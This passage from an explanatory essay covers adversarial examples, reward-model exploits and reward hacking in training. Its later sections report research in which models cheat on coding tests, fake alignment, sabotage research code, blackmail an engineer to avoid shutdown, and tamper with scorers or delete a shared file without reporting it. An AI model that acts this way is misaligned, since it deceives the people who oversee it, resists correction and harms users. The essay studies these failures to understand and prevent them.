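These errors lie within the training distribution by the tests of support and density, and a detector would have no basis for flagging them, since they look like any other point. Only the density ratio is high, because an attacker who always submits an error from a set with probability 10⁻²⁰ under the training distribution makes that set 10²⁰ times more common.

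Adversarial inputs can have the same distribution as the original data. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) considers data on two spheres and creates adversarial points by moving each data point to the matching place on the other sphere. If the two spheres are equally likely, the new points have exactly the same distribution as the old ones. They are adversarial because of their relation to the particular examples the network learned from.

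It is uncertain how much of this applies to images. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a similar limit in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They constructed a set that contains 1 per cent of the digits but is on average 6.59 away from a random digit. A real network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Its errors were much closer than its error rate required, and the result for spheres does not explain why. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls that result "a warning about geometry" and notes that real images may lie near a structured surface of far fewer dimensions.

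### Errors in random noise

For photographs, the error rate under random noise predicts adversarial examples better than the ordinary error rate does. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a model whose boundary between two classes is flat. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in an image. If a given fraction of the noisy copies fall on the wrong side of the boundary, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

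d = zσ,

where z again corresponds to that fraction. With an error rate of 1 per cent and σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy is about 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.5, away. The nearest error is more than 20 times closer than the random changes that reveal it.

For most test images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the nearest error that Ford and colleagues found was roughly where the formula predicted, even though neural networks do not have flat boundaries. For one picture of a panda, the network classified 0.1 per cent of noisy copies as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. But when they searched for any wrong label, they found one at 0.024, so the noise errors of a single class can lead to an overestimate of the distance to the nearest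 error.

Among defences against adversarial examples, robustness to adversarial changes and robustness to noise also tend to go together. Several published defences that were later broken by new attacks had not improved performance on noisy inputs either. One MNIST model was an exception because it resisted small adversarial changes but handled noise no better.

Ford and colleagues thus trace adversarial examples to ordinary errors, but these are errors on noisy images, which already differ in distribution from the clean training images. Under the noise distribution, the error nearest the clean image has a higher probability density than a typical noisy copy because it is closer to that image, yet random sampling almost never produces it.

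### On and off the data manifold

A popular explanation for adversarial examples is that they lie off the data manifold, the thin region of input space thought to contain natural examples. According to this view, training shapes a model's behaviour on the manifold but leaves it arbitrary elsewhere.

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), Stutz, Hein and Schiele tested whether adversarial examples leave the data manifold, using images of the letters A to J. They generated the images from 1,000 fonts by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters, so they knew the manifold exactly. They then found adversarial examples by changing pixels, and looked for the closest image to each that their generator could produce. It was nearly always the original image. The changes had therefore left the manifold almost at right angles, and the altered images had zero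 probability under the training distribution.

This puts the images outside the support, but it does not explain why the classifier fails on them. The letters vary in six continuous ways and the images have 784 pixels, so a random change to the pixels also moves an image off the manifold almost at right angles. Random changes as large as the adversarial ones generally reduce the classifier's accuracy much less.

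Stutz and colleagues also searched along the manifold, by changing the position and shape of a letter without changing which letter it was. They found errors there too, though with more difficulty. These errors are inside the support, and Stutz and colleagues regard them as ordinary errors found by deliberate search. When they increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, test error fell and errors on the manifold became harder to find, but the usual pixel attacks succeeded about as often as before.

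Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used much more training data. Their classifier predicts whether a curve in a drawing crosses itself. A program generated the drawings and computed the correct labels, so they could train the classifier on 66 million images without repeating one.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 98.75% |
| Strongest attack along the manifold | 94.8% |
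| Barely visible pixel attack | 12.86% |
| Same pixel attack, after training with random noise | 92.84% |

The errors on the manifold were mostly on difficult images. About 53 per cent of the classifier's ordinary errors were on images very close to the true boundary, where a curve only just crosses itself or just fails to, although only 6 per cent of all images were that close. Errors from the attack along the manifold also tended to be near the boundary, whereas the pixel attack worked on easy and difficult images alike.

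This is strong evidence for the off-manifold explanation in one artificial task, because Kindermans and Staats changed the suspected cause. They added noise to the training images, which spread the training distribution over the region the attack uses, and most of the failures disappeared. But the noisy images were mostly unlike the attacked ones. A typical noisy image was 4.8 away from its clean original, whereas the attack moved images by only 0.15. With the noise added, the attacked images were inside the support of the training distribution, but training would almost never have included an image so close to a clean curve. The noise may have helped by smoothing the classifier's boundary as well as by covering the region the attack uses.

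Noise training also has limits. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of the images and doubled the size of the attack, accuracy after noise training fell to 88.52 per cent. They note that similar training helped much less with photographs in experiments by Ford and colleagues.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* that errors on the manifold matter more than the off-manifold explanation suggests. They approximated the manifold of real images with generative models, which learn to produce images like those they are trained on. On CIFAR-10, an attack through the generative model reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 91.80 to 3.41 per cent, and a pixel attack reduced it to 5.39 per cent. But the pixel attack did very slightly more damage on ImageNet and clearly more on MNIST, where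 it reduced accuracy to 3.92 per cent, compared with 10.74 per cent for the generative attack.

The comparison is not quite fair, because a small change inside a generative model can alter many pixels by a large amount. Xiao and colleagues therefore ran a second test with changes of equal size. CIFAR-10 images can vary in 3,072 directions, and the attack was more effective along those in which the training images vary most. It reduced accuracy to 12 per cent when limited to the 500 directions with the most variation, and to 22 per cent when limited to the 500 with the least.

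The results of Xiao and colleagues conflict less with those of Kindermans and Staats than they appear to. A generative model can produce images that nobody would photograph, so some of the errors counted as on the manifold may lie off it. The CIFAR-10 classifier also learned from far fewer images than the curve classifier, and the experiments on letters suggest that errors on the manifold are common when data are scarce. Training against one kind of attack gave little protection from the other. A CIFAR-10 model trained against pixel attacks kept 50.18 per cent accuracy under them but only 8.51 per cent under attacks through the generative model.

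One defence is to detect images off the manifold and either reject them or move them back onto it. Kindermans and Staats note that such defences have a poor record, which they attribute to the difficulty of learning an accurate manifold. An image can therefore lie outside the support of the training distribution without any available detector flagging it. In a comment quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Eliezer Yudkowsky expected learned functions to break on such inputs, which were absent from the training distribution but look typical of it.

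### Patterns that people do not use

Under the off-manifold explanation, a model's response to an adversarial change is arbitrary. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that models respond to real patterns in the data. A pattern may predict the right label on natural images, yet be so faint that people never notice it and a small change reverses it.

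The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" began with the CIFAR-10 training images. The researchers altered each image slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that plainly showed a dog might now be labelled "cat", so a person would learn nothing useful about cats from the new training set. The researchers trained a new model on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

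When the researchers chose the new classes at random, the model classified 63.3 per cent of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In another version, they always moved a given class to the same wrong class, so visible shapes were consistently paired with the wrong label. The model still scored 43.7 per cent, compared with 95.3 per cent after ordinary training. The adversarial changes must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

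These results make it harder to say whether adversarial inputs lie outside the training distribution. The combination of a dog's shape and a cat's faint patterns may be outside the support of that distribution. But the shape and the patterns are each common in the training data, so a detector that checked them one at a time would find nothing unfamiliar. The model's response to the cat patterns is also correct for natural images.

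The results also help explain why models share mistakes. Two models trained on similar data are likely to learn the same faint patterns, so a change that fools one often fools the other. In support of this, Ilyas and colleagues found that the network designs that learned most from the relabelled images were also most often fooled by adversarial examples made for the original classifier.

Not every adversarial example fits this account. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a counterexample by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial changes that did not transfer between models and from which a new model learned nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots of one trained model. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that some of the faint patterns are entangled with patterns people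 recognise, which would make them less alien than they look.

Similar attacks may also work on people. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes work by Gaziv and colleagues, who trained image classifiers to resist small changes to images and then looked for larger changes that still caused errors. These larger changes also altered the judgements of people who saw the images for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size did not. The changes were less than a quarter the size of the typical difference between two ImageNet photographs.

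### The worst nearby distribution

An adversarial test can itself be described as a test under distributional shift. Let e(x) be 1 if a model errs on x and 0 otherwise, and let an attacker change each input by some δ no larger than ε. The model's error rate under the best possible attack is

E_p[ max e(x + δ) ], with the maximum taken over all δ of size at most ε.

The adversarial error rate is the error rate on the worst distribution that someone could create by moving each input a distance of at most ε. Moving every input to its worst point produces this distribution, because no input can contribute more error than it does there. The CIFAR-10 classifier whose accuracy fell from 91.80 to 5.39 per cent was wrong nearly 95 per cent of the time on a distribution that would look almost unchanged to a person.

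*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, accordingly treats adversarial accuracy as a lower bound on accuracy under any shift of the permitted kind. The bound does not cover changes such as fog or a new camera, which alter photographs by more than a tiny ε, and for most natural changes nobody has a good mathematical description of what to permit. Training against pixel attacks can even reduce accuracy under other shifts. Ford and colleagues found that it lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under the most severe change of contrast from about 85 to 55 per cent.

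"Nearby" can also be defined by a limit on the density ratio. The worst nearby distribution in this sense concentrates on existing errors as far as the limit allows. The attacker who compares two models works this way, with a ratio of about 91. So does best-of-n, which can return a draft quite unlike the typical one. The pixel attacker moves each image only slightly but may land entirely outside the support, where the ratio is infinite. A model can be safe from one kind of nearby distribution and fail badly on the other, which is a reason to doubt that robustness to pixel attacks would protect a reward model from best-of-n.

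### Unusual positions in Go

Attacks on Go programs do not involve small changes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that beat KataGo in 97 per cent of games, although human amateurs can beat the program. The program steers the game towards positions in which KataGo's stones form a large ring, which KataGo treats as safe until it is too late to save it. A strong human player learned to win in the same way without a computer's help.

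KataGo learned by playing against itself, and such rings of stones are rare in games between strong players. They were probably within the support of the training distribution, since self-play includes some random moves and could in principle reach almost any legal position. But their density in training was very low, and the adversary creates them in nearly every game, so the density ratio is very large. The board also looks odd to an experienced player, so a detector might well flag it.

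Adding such positions to the training games did not make KataGo robust, which suggests that their rarity is not the whole problem. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developers had already added ring positions to its training, and a newly trained adversary still won 91 per cent of games against the updated program. Repeated rounds of attack and retraining produced a program that a new adversary beat 81 per cent of the time. A program with a different network design, a vision transformer, lost 78 per cent of its games to another adversary.

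Most of the reliable new attacks were again variations on the ring. The repaired programs had learned to handle the versions they had met but not the general idea. This failure to generalise explains more here than the novelty of the positions does, because people who understand why a ring can be captured do not need to see every version. Each variation could still be called a new shift, since its details were new.

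### Gibberish and fluent text

Reward models offer a clearer case of inputs far from the training data. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to find meaningless text that a reward model scores highly. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that ranked first on a public benchmark for reward models. They compared its scores for the gibberish with its scores for answers that GPT-5 wrote to the same 100 prompts.

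| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random strings of tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Gibberish, first search method | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish, second search method | 43.78 | 100% |

The gibberish is outside the training distribution in almost every sense. It mixes fragments of code and several languages, and no one would write it in answer to a question. Its density in ordinary text is negligible, the search gives it an enormous density ratio, and a reader or a simple program could flag it. The one doubtful test is whether it lies outside the distribution's support, which is usually a doubtful test for text.

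Random strings are outside the training distribution in the same ways, yet the reward model scored them below zero. None of the 800 that Zhang and colleagues tried beat GPT-5's answer, so probably fewer than 0.4 per cent of such strings would. Being unfamiliar is therefore not enough to earn text a high score. The reward model makes extreme errors on a small part of a huge unfamiliar region, and only a search finds them. The errors were also sensitive to length in one set of experiments, where cutting the gibberish from 2,048 tokens to 1,792 reduced its average score from above 30 to about 7.

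Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in a second reward model, built on Qwen. They trained without a KL penalty and designed the search to move outside natural language, so their results show what a reward model can score highly rather than what ordinary training is likely to produce.

Most of the hacks that earlier researchers found in reward models are readable text. For example, reward models tend to overrate long answers and answers that flatter the user. Such answers occur in the training data, so they are inside the support of the training distribution and need not have low density. Optimisation makes them more common, which changes only the density ratio. A filter that rejects gibberish would let them through, and a careful reader might too, by mistaking length for thoroughness.

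## Reward hacking that language models learn in training

When training rewards an answer that the grader should have failed, it can change how the model behaves on quite different tasks. Suppose a language model has to write a function that sorts a list. The grader runs a test program and passes the function if the program exits with the code that signals success. The model's function makes the program exit with that code before any test has finished, so the grader passes it. Training then makes the model more likely to use this trick. Later, a user asks the model to repair a data pipeline, and it disables the pipeline's checks instead of fixing the fault.

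All three causes appear in this invented case. The false pass is the grader's error, optimisation turns the trick into a habit, and the pipeline is a shift away from the training tasks. But the model first cheats on a training task, so a difference between training and use cannot explain that first hack. Training then makes the trick far more frequent, as it did with the Sudoku grids ending in 7, but that shift in the model's behaviour results from the grader's error.

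### The boat that went in circles

The best-known early example involves only one task, playing the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise its score in the game. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

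The agent did this in the game it trained on. The score was a fixed rule rather than a learned model, so it had no training distribution from which its inputs could shift. One could say that the researchers' assumption held for human players, who mostly try to finish, and failed for a player who did not. That would be a shift from the players the researchers had in mind, but the agent itself experienced no shift.

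The points for targets are what engineers call a shaping reward, an extra reward along the way that makes a task easier to learn. As Google DeepMind (2020) explains, a shaping reward can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based. A potential-based reward gives every situation s a number Φ(s) and, leaving aside any discount on later rewards, pays

Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. If Φ measures progress along the course, a circle that ends where it began pays nothing in total, because the gains and losses cancel. CoastRunners pays for the same targets again and again, so every circle makes a profit.

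Circling was therefore the best policy under the score, and a perfect learner would have found it too. By contrast, the CoinRun agent that ignored a moved coin had the right reward but learned the wrong goal. OpenAI's suggested remedies accordingly concern the source of the reward, and include human demonstrations, human feedback and a "common sense" reward inferred from many similar games. OpenAI added that a learned reward function might have adversarial examples of its own, which would give high reward to behaviour that serves no sensible goal.

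### From cheating on tests to sabotage

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported an experiment that included the other tasks (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*). They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in extra training documents or in the prompt. One way was to exit the test program early with the success code. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding environments (tasks with their tools and graders) from Anthropic's real training runs, choosing ones they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

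The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to behave worse on tests that had nothing to do with passing code checks, in ways the coding environments had not rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its answers contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When they had it work on the code for their own research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. It also cooperated with imaginary criminals.

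Three changes limited the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour. The first was to prevent the model from cheating. The second was to make its safety training more varied. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts produced a model that behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it used tools to carry out work over many steps. The third, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

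Inoculation prompting provides the strongest evidence about cause. The grader made the same mistakes and the model exploited them just as often, yet much less misbehaviour followed, so the false passes alone cannot determine how a model behaves on other tasks. A likely explanation is that training strengthens instruction-following when the model cheats with permission, but strengthens the character of an assistant that deceives the people it works for when the model cheats without it.

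The experiment shows what can happen once a model learns to cheat, but not how often models learn to cheat in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the tricks and picked environments where those tricks would work.

### Models that side with the grader

A model that has learned to cheat may have learned a few specific tricks or a general aim of scoring well with whatever grader it faces. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the general aim reward-seeking and define it by how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The boat agent hacked its reward but may not have been reward-seeking in this sense, since nothing suggests that it had a concept of a grader.

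Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that seeks the grader's approval acts like one that pursues its developers' goals whenever the grader is right. To distinguish the two, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed models' beliefs about what graders and users preferred. They trained two copies of a model on invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one method of building a list in Python, and users preferred an equivalent method. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and counted how often each used the first method.

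They needed the opposing preference because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too, and early trials had run into this problem. Let R₁ be the rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it and the other party does not, and R₂ the rate when the preferences are reversed. The measure is

logit R₁ − logit R₂, where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)).

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified which party each version was trained to please.

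They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Over 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots sided more with the grader on average, while their choices between the other parties stayed flat or changed comparatively little. If later snapshots were simply better at absorbing documents, those other choices should have changed too.

In another test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A late snapshot broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when, according to the documents, the grader rewarded task completion and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and 9 per cent of the time when the two preferences were swapped. An early snapshot broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. The odds of a broken promise were thus about 68 times as high in the first condition as in the second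 for the late snapshot, and about twice as high for the early one. The difference between conditions is more informative than either rate alone, because both sets of documents made the early snapshot break far fewer promises than before, probably by drawing attention to honesty.

Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to hack their rewards. These versions shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. All these results come from coding tasks, and the researchers expect reward-seeking to vary with the setting.

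This habit may be harder to remove than the CoinRun agent's. Training with a wider range of coin positions fixed the agent's habit, because the added levels rewarded reaching the coin and not reaching the wall. Training cannot reward a language model for ignoring the grader's preferences, because the grader sets the reward. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a policy that predicts the grader correctly gets a high reward every time, so training cannot penalise the reason behind its choices.

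### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

A simplified calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a model can earn a reward either with a trick that works in only one environment or with a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards, which works in every environment. At the start, the trick is a million times more likely than the general strategy. Each of 1,000 training updates multiplies the weight of any strategy that earned a reward by 1.02. With a single environment, both strategies gain equally, so the trick remains a million times more likely. With 100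 environments and a separate trick for each, every trick gains from only 10 updates, which multiply its weight by about 1.2. The general strategy gains from all 1,000, which multiply its weight by about 400 million, so it ends up more than 300 times as likely as any one trick.

The calculation assumes that the general strategy gets credit at every update, even while it is extremely rare. In practice, training can reinforce only what the model tries. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model of the same question, examines how much variety is needed to make up for a low initial probability of reward-seeking. The boundary beyond which reward-seeking wins is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the initial probability requires multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor.

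This is compatible with the Anthropic experiment, where more varied safety training reduced misbehaviour. Training in varied environments favours strategies that are rewarded in all of them, and honest work is one of these if the graders are accurate. If some environments reward cheating, honest work gets less reward there, and a model that does whatever the grader rewards has the advantage. The prediction is still theoretical. The o3 results fit it, since reward-seeking grew with more training, but Højmark and colleagues did not vary the mix of environments while holding the amount of training fixed.

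### Which alignment training carries over

If bad behaviour learned in training can spread to new situations, good behaviour might too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to remove a failure that Anthropic had found in Claude 4. In fictional dilemmas, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged a rival's work. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

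The developers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas much like those in the test, in which the assistant always behaved well. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and training on 85 million tokens of such examples lowered it to about 1 per cent. Yet this training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits.

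A different set of examples reached the same rate with 3 million tokens. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, so the assistant had nothing to gain and no tools to misuse. These examples were much less like the test, and the resulting model also did better on the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude revised each answer against its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent instead of 1 per cent. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits of the constitution documents persisted after reinforcement learning.

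Kutasov and colleagues considered whether rewards had taught Claude 4 to blackmail, and concluded that a gap in its safety training was largely responsible. That training consisted mostly of chat without tools, so in agentic dilemmas the model fell back on what it had learned from pretraining text, including science fiction about AIs. If they are right, the blackmail was a failure to generalise and did not require a faulty grader. They do not think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it.

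### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a benchmark for reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the benchmark, in which each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of every variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report doing so.

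| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The rates for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

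The differences are far too large to be chance, and they matter to anyone choosing an agent, but they do little to explain why a model cheats. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4 per cent, the same as a model that cheats 4 per cent of the time in every scenario. The first pattern suggests a particular trick and the second a general tendency to cheat. A low rate also doesn't show how the developer achieved it. One company may have repaired the graders in its training environments, while another left them faulty and trained the model not to cheat afterwards.

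Instructions also change how often models cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Overall cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Four models cheated more when told not to. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure.

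What an agent has seen also affects how often it cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) let agents read a shared record of their teammates' work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat themselves cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those whose earlier record had been empty. The cheating spread without further training. A cheating rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting, and a difference in rates between two settings may have nothing to do with how the model learned.

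Detection also adds errors, since it usually relies on people or language models as judges. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both can be unreliable. If a judge wrongly flagged one honest run in 200, a model that never cheated would appear to cheat in 0.5 per cent of runs. That would hardly affect the figure for Grok 4.7, but it would account for more than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's. Efroni's solution is to add hacks to the tasks and choose ones that a program can recognise automatically.

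The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran each of several models 475 times on cybersecurity tasks. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 per cent. The differences between the three OpenAI models are small enough that they could be due to chance. CyberScoop reports that the institute found no link between cheating and capability, which counts against the idea that models cheat simply because they are capable enough to. It also reports that researchers suspect training and alignment methods are the cause. If training is the cause, these results don't show whether the fault lies in the graders or in what the models learned from them.

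### A fault of the grader or of generalisation

The argument that the grader is at fault is strongest for the first hack. CoastRunners gave more reward for circling than for racing, and a test program that accepts an early exit gives a trick the same reward as a working function. A model that learns to maximise such a reward has learned what it was trained to do. In the experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour. A later Anthropic study, which InternetUA mentions, likewise found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

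Faulty grading does not determine how far the habit spreads. Inoculation prompting left the false passes in place but removed most of the spread, although Højmark and colleagues caution that it can still lead to undesirable generalisation. Other experiments changed models' behaviour without changing the grader. In preliminary work, Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to cheat but contained no examples of it. Cheating then rose or fell depending on the documents. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two models on different documents about their intended values, then gave both the same alignment training. The models adopted different values.

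The two faults also interact. Suppose a model can solve 90 per cent of its training tasks honestly, and a trick would fool the grader on a fifth of the rest. A policy of always working honestly earns a reward on 90 per cent of tasks, while a policy of doing whatever the grader rewards earns one on 92 per cent, so training favours the second policy. If engineers repair the grader, both policies earn a reward on 90 per cent of tasks and training no longer favours either. Which one the model follows then depends on what it learned earlier and how it generalises. Repairing graders therefore removes the pressure towards reward-seeking but does not guarantee honesty. If engineers teach the model good values while the graders still reward cheating, the two parts of its training work against each other.

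On this evidence, the grader is the main cause of the first hack, and generalisation causes most of the misbehaviour that follows on other tasks, so developers have reason to work on both. Anthropic says it is expanding its alignment training and has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misbehaviour. It also says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

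## How experiments and incident records assign a cause

MacDiarmid and colleagues linked cheating to wider misbehaviour by repeating the training with cheating prevented and comparing the results. Engineers investigating a failure can do the same on a smaller scale by changing one thing, keeping everything else fixed, and checking whether the failure goes away.

### What each cause predicts

The table shows what to expect from four such changes if a single cause is responsible.

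| Change | Classification error | Distributional shift | Optimisation pressure | Confounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retest on fresh data from the training distribution | Failures are about as common as in use | Failures are much rarer than in use | Failures are rare without the search and common with it | The fresh data may differ from the original data, and a small test misses rare errors |
| Retrain on data from the new distribution | Little gain beyond what more data of the old kind would bring | Most failures disappear | Failures fall, then return as the search finds other errors | Retraining also adds data and may correct old labels |
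| Vary the pressure and keep the grader | No change | No change, if something other than the search caused the shift | Failures rise with the pressure | More pressure also moves outputs away from the training data |
| Replace the grader with a better one and keep the pressure | Failures fall in line with the grader's error rate | Failures fall only if the new grader is better on the new inputs | Failures fall but may return under more pressure | The new grader may share the old one's errors, or may have learned from newer data |

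Suppose the textbook publisher finds that 10 per cent of its best-of-100 answers are bad, but only 3 per cent are bad when it picks at random among the drafts that pass. Choosing the top-scoring draft must be causing some of the bad answers, but this comparison does not show whether those answers were unlike the grader's training data. To find out, teachers could mark a few thousand ordinary drafts. If the grader overrates similar answers among them, selection is making an error on a familiar kind of answer more common. If the ordinary drafts contain nothing similar, the grader's training data probably didn't include such answers.

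### Retesting on fresh data

When retesting a model, it is hard to be sure that the new data come from the same distribution as the old. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Image classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images.

Optimisation pressure was one possible cause, because researchers had spent years choosing models partly by their scores on the old test set and might have selected models that happened to suit those images. If so, progress on the old test should have carried over poorly to the new one. But models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and the gaps between models were larger on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

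Logan Engstrom and colleagues later traced much of this difficulty to how the team had chosen the images. The team had matched new images to old ones by the share of annotators who agreed with the label, but estimated each share from only a few people. A small panel can agree with a label by chance even when most people would find the image unclear, so the new images that appeared to match were harder on average. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The error is a case of regressional Goodhart, since the team had selected images by a noisy measure.

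### Splitting a fall in performance

When a model does worse in a new setting, the new inputs may be harder, unfamiliar, or labelled differently. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for dividing the drop in performance among these three explanations.

Let p and q be the distributions of inputs in training and in use. Let R_p(x) be the model's error rate on input x under the training labels, and R_q(x) its error rate under the labels that apply in use. These two can only be compared on inputs that occur in both settings, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution

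s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

which is large only where p and q both are. The rise in error is then the sum of three terms:

- harder familiar cases: the average of R_p over s, minus its average over p
- changed labels: the average of R_q − R_p over s
- unfamiliar cases: the average of R_q over q, minus its average over s.

Suppose the school grader is moved to a group of schools where half the answers are in Portuguese and the teachers use a slightly different standard.

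| Kind of answer | Share in training | Share at new schools | Share in s | Error, old standard | Error, new standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, English | 75% | 25% | 60% | 1% | 2% |
| Long, English | 25% | 25% | 40% | 5% | 7% |
| Portuguese | 0% | 50% | 0% | – | 20% |

The grader's error rate is 2 per cent in training and 12.25 per cent at the new schools. On the shared distribution, it is 2.6 per cent under the old standard and 4 per cent under the new one. Harder familiar cases therefore account for 0.6 points of the 10.25-point rise, changed labels for 1.4 and unfamiliar cases for 8.25. Most of the benefit should come from marking Portuguese answers, and little from agreeing on a standard.

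In practice nobody knows p and q, so Cai and colleagues use a classifier to estimate density ratios. They give more weight to training inputs that resemble inputs from use, and vice versa. They then treat the reweighted examples as samples from the shared distribution.

They checked the method on shifts they had arranged themselves, using US census data to predict whether a person has a job.

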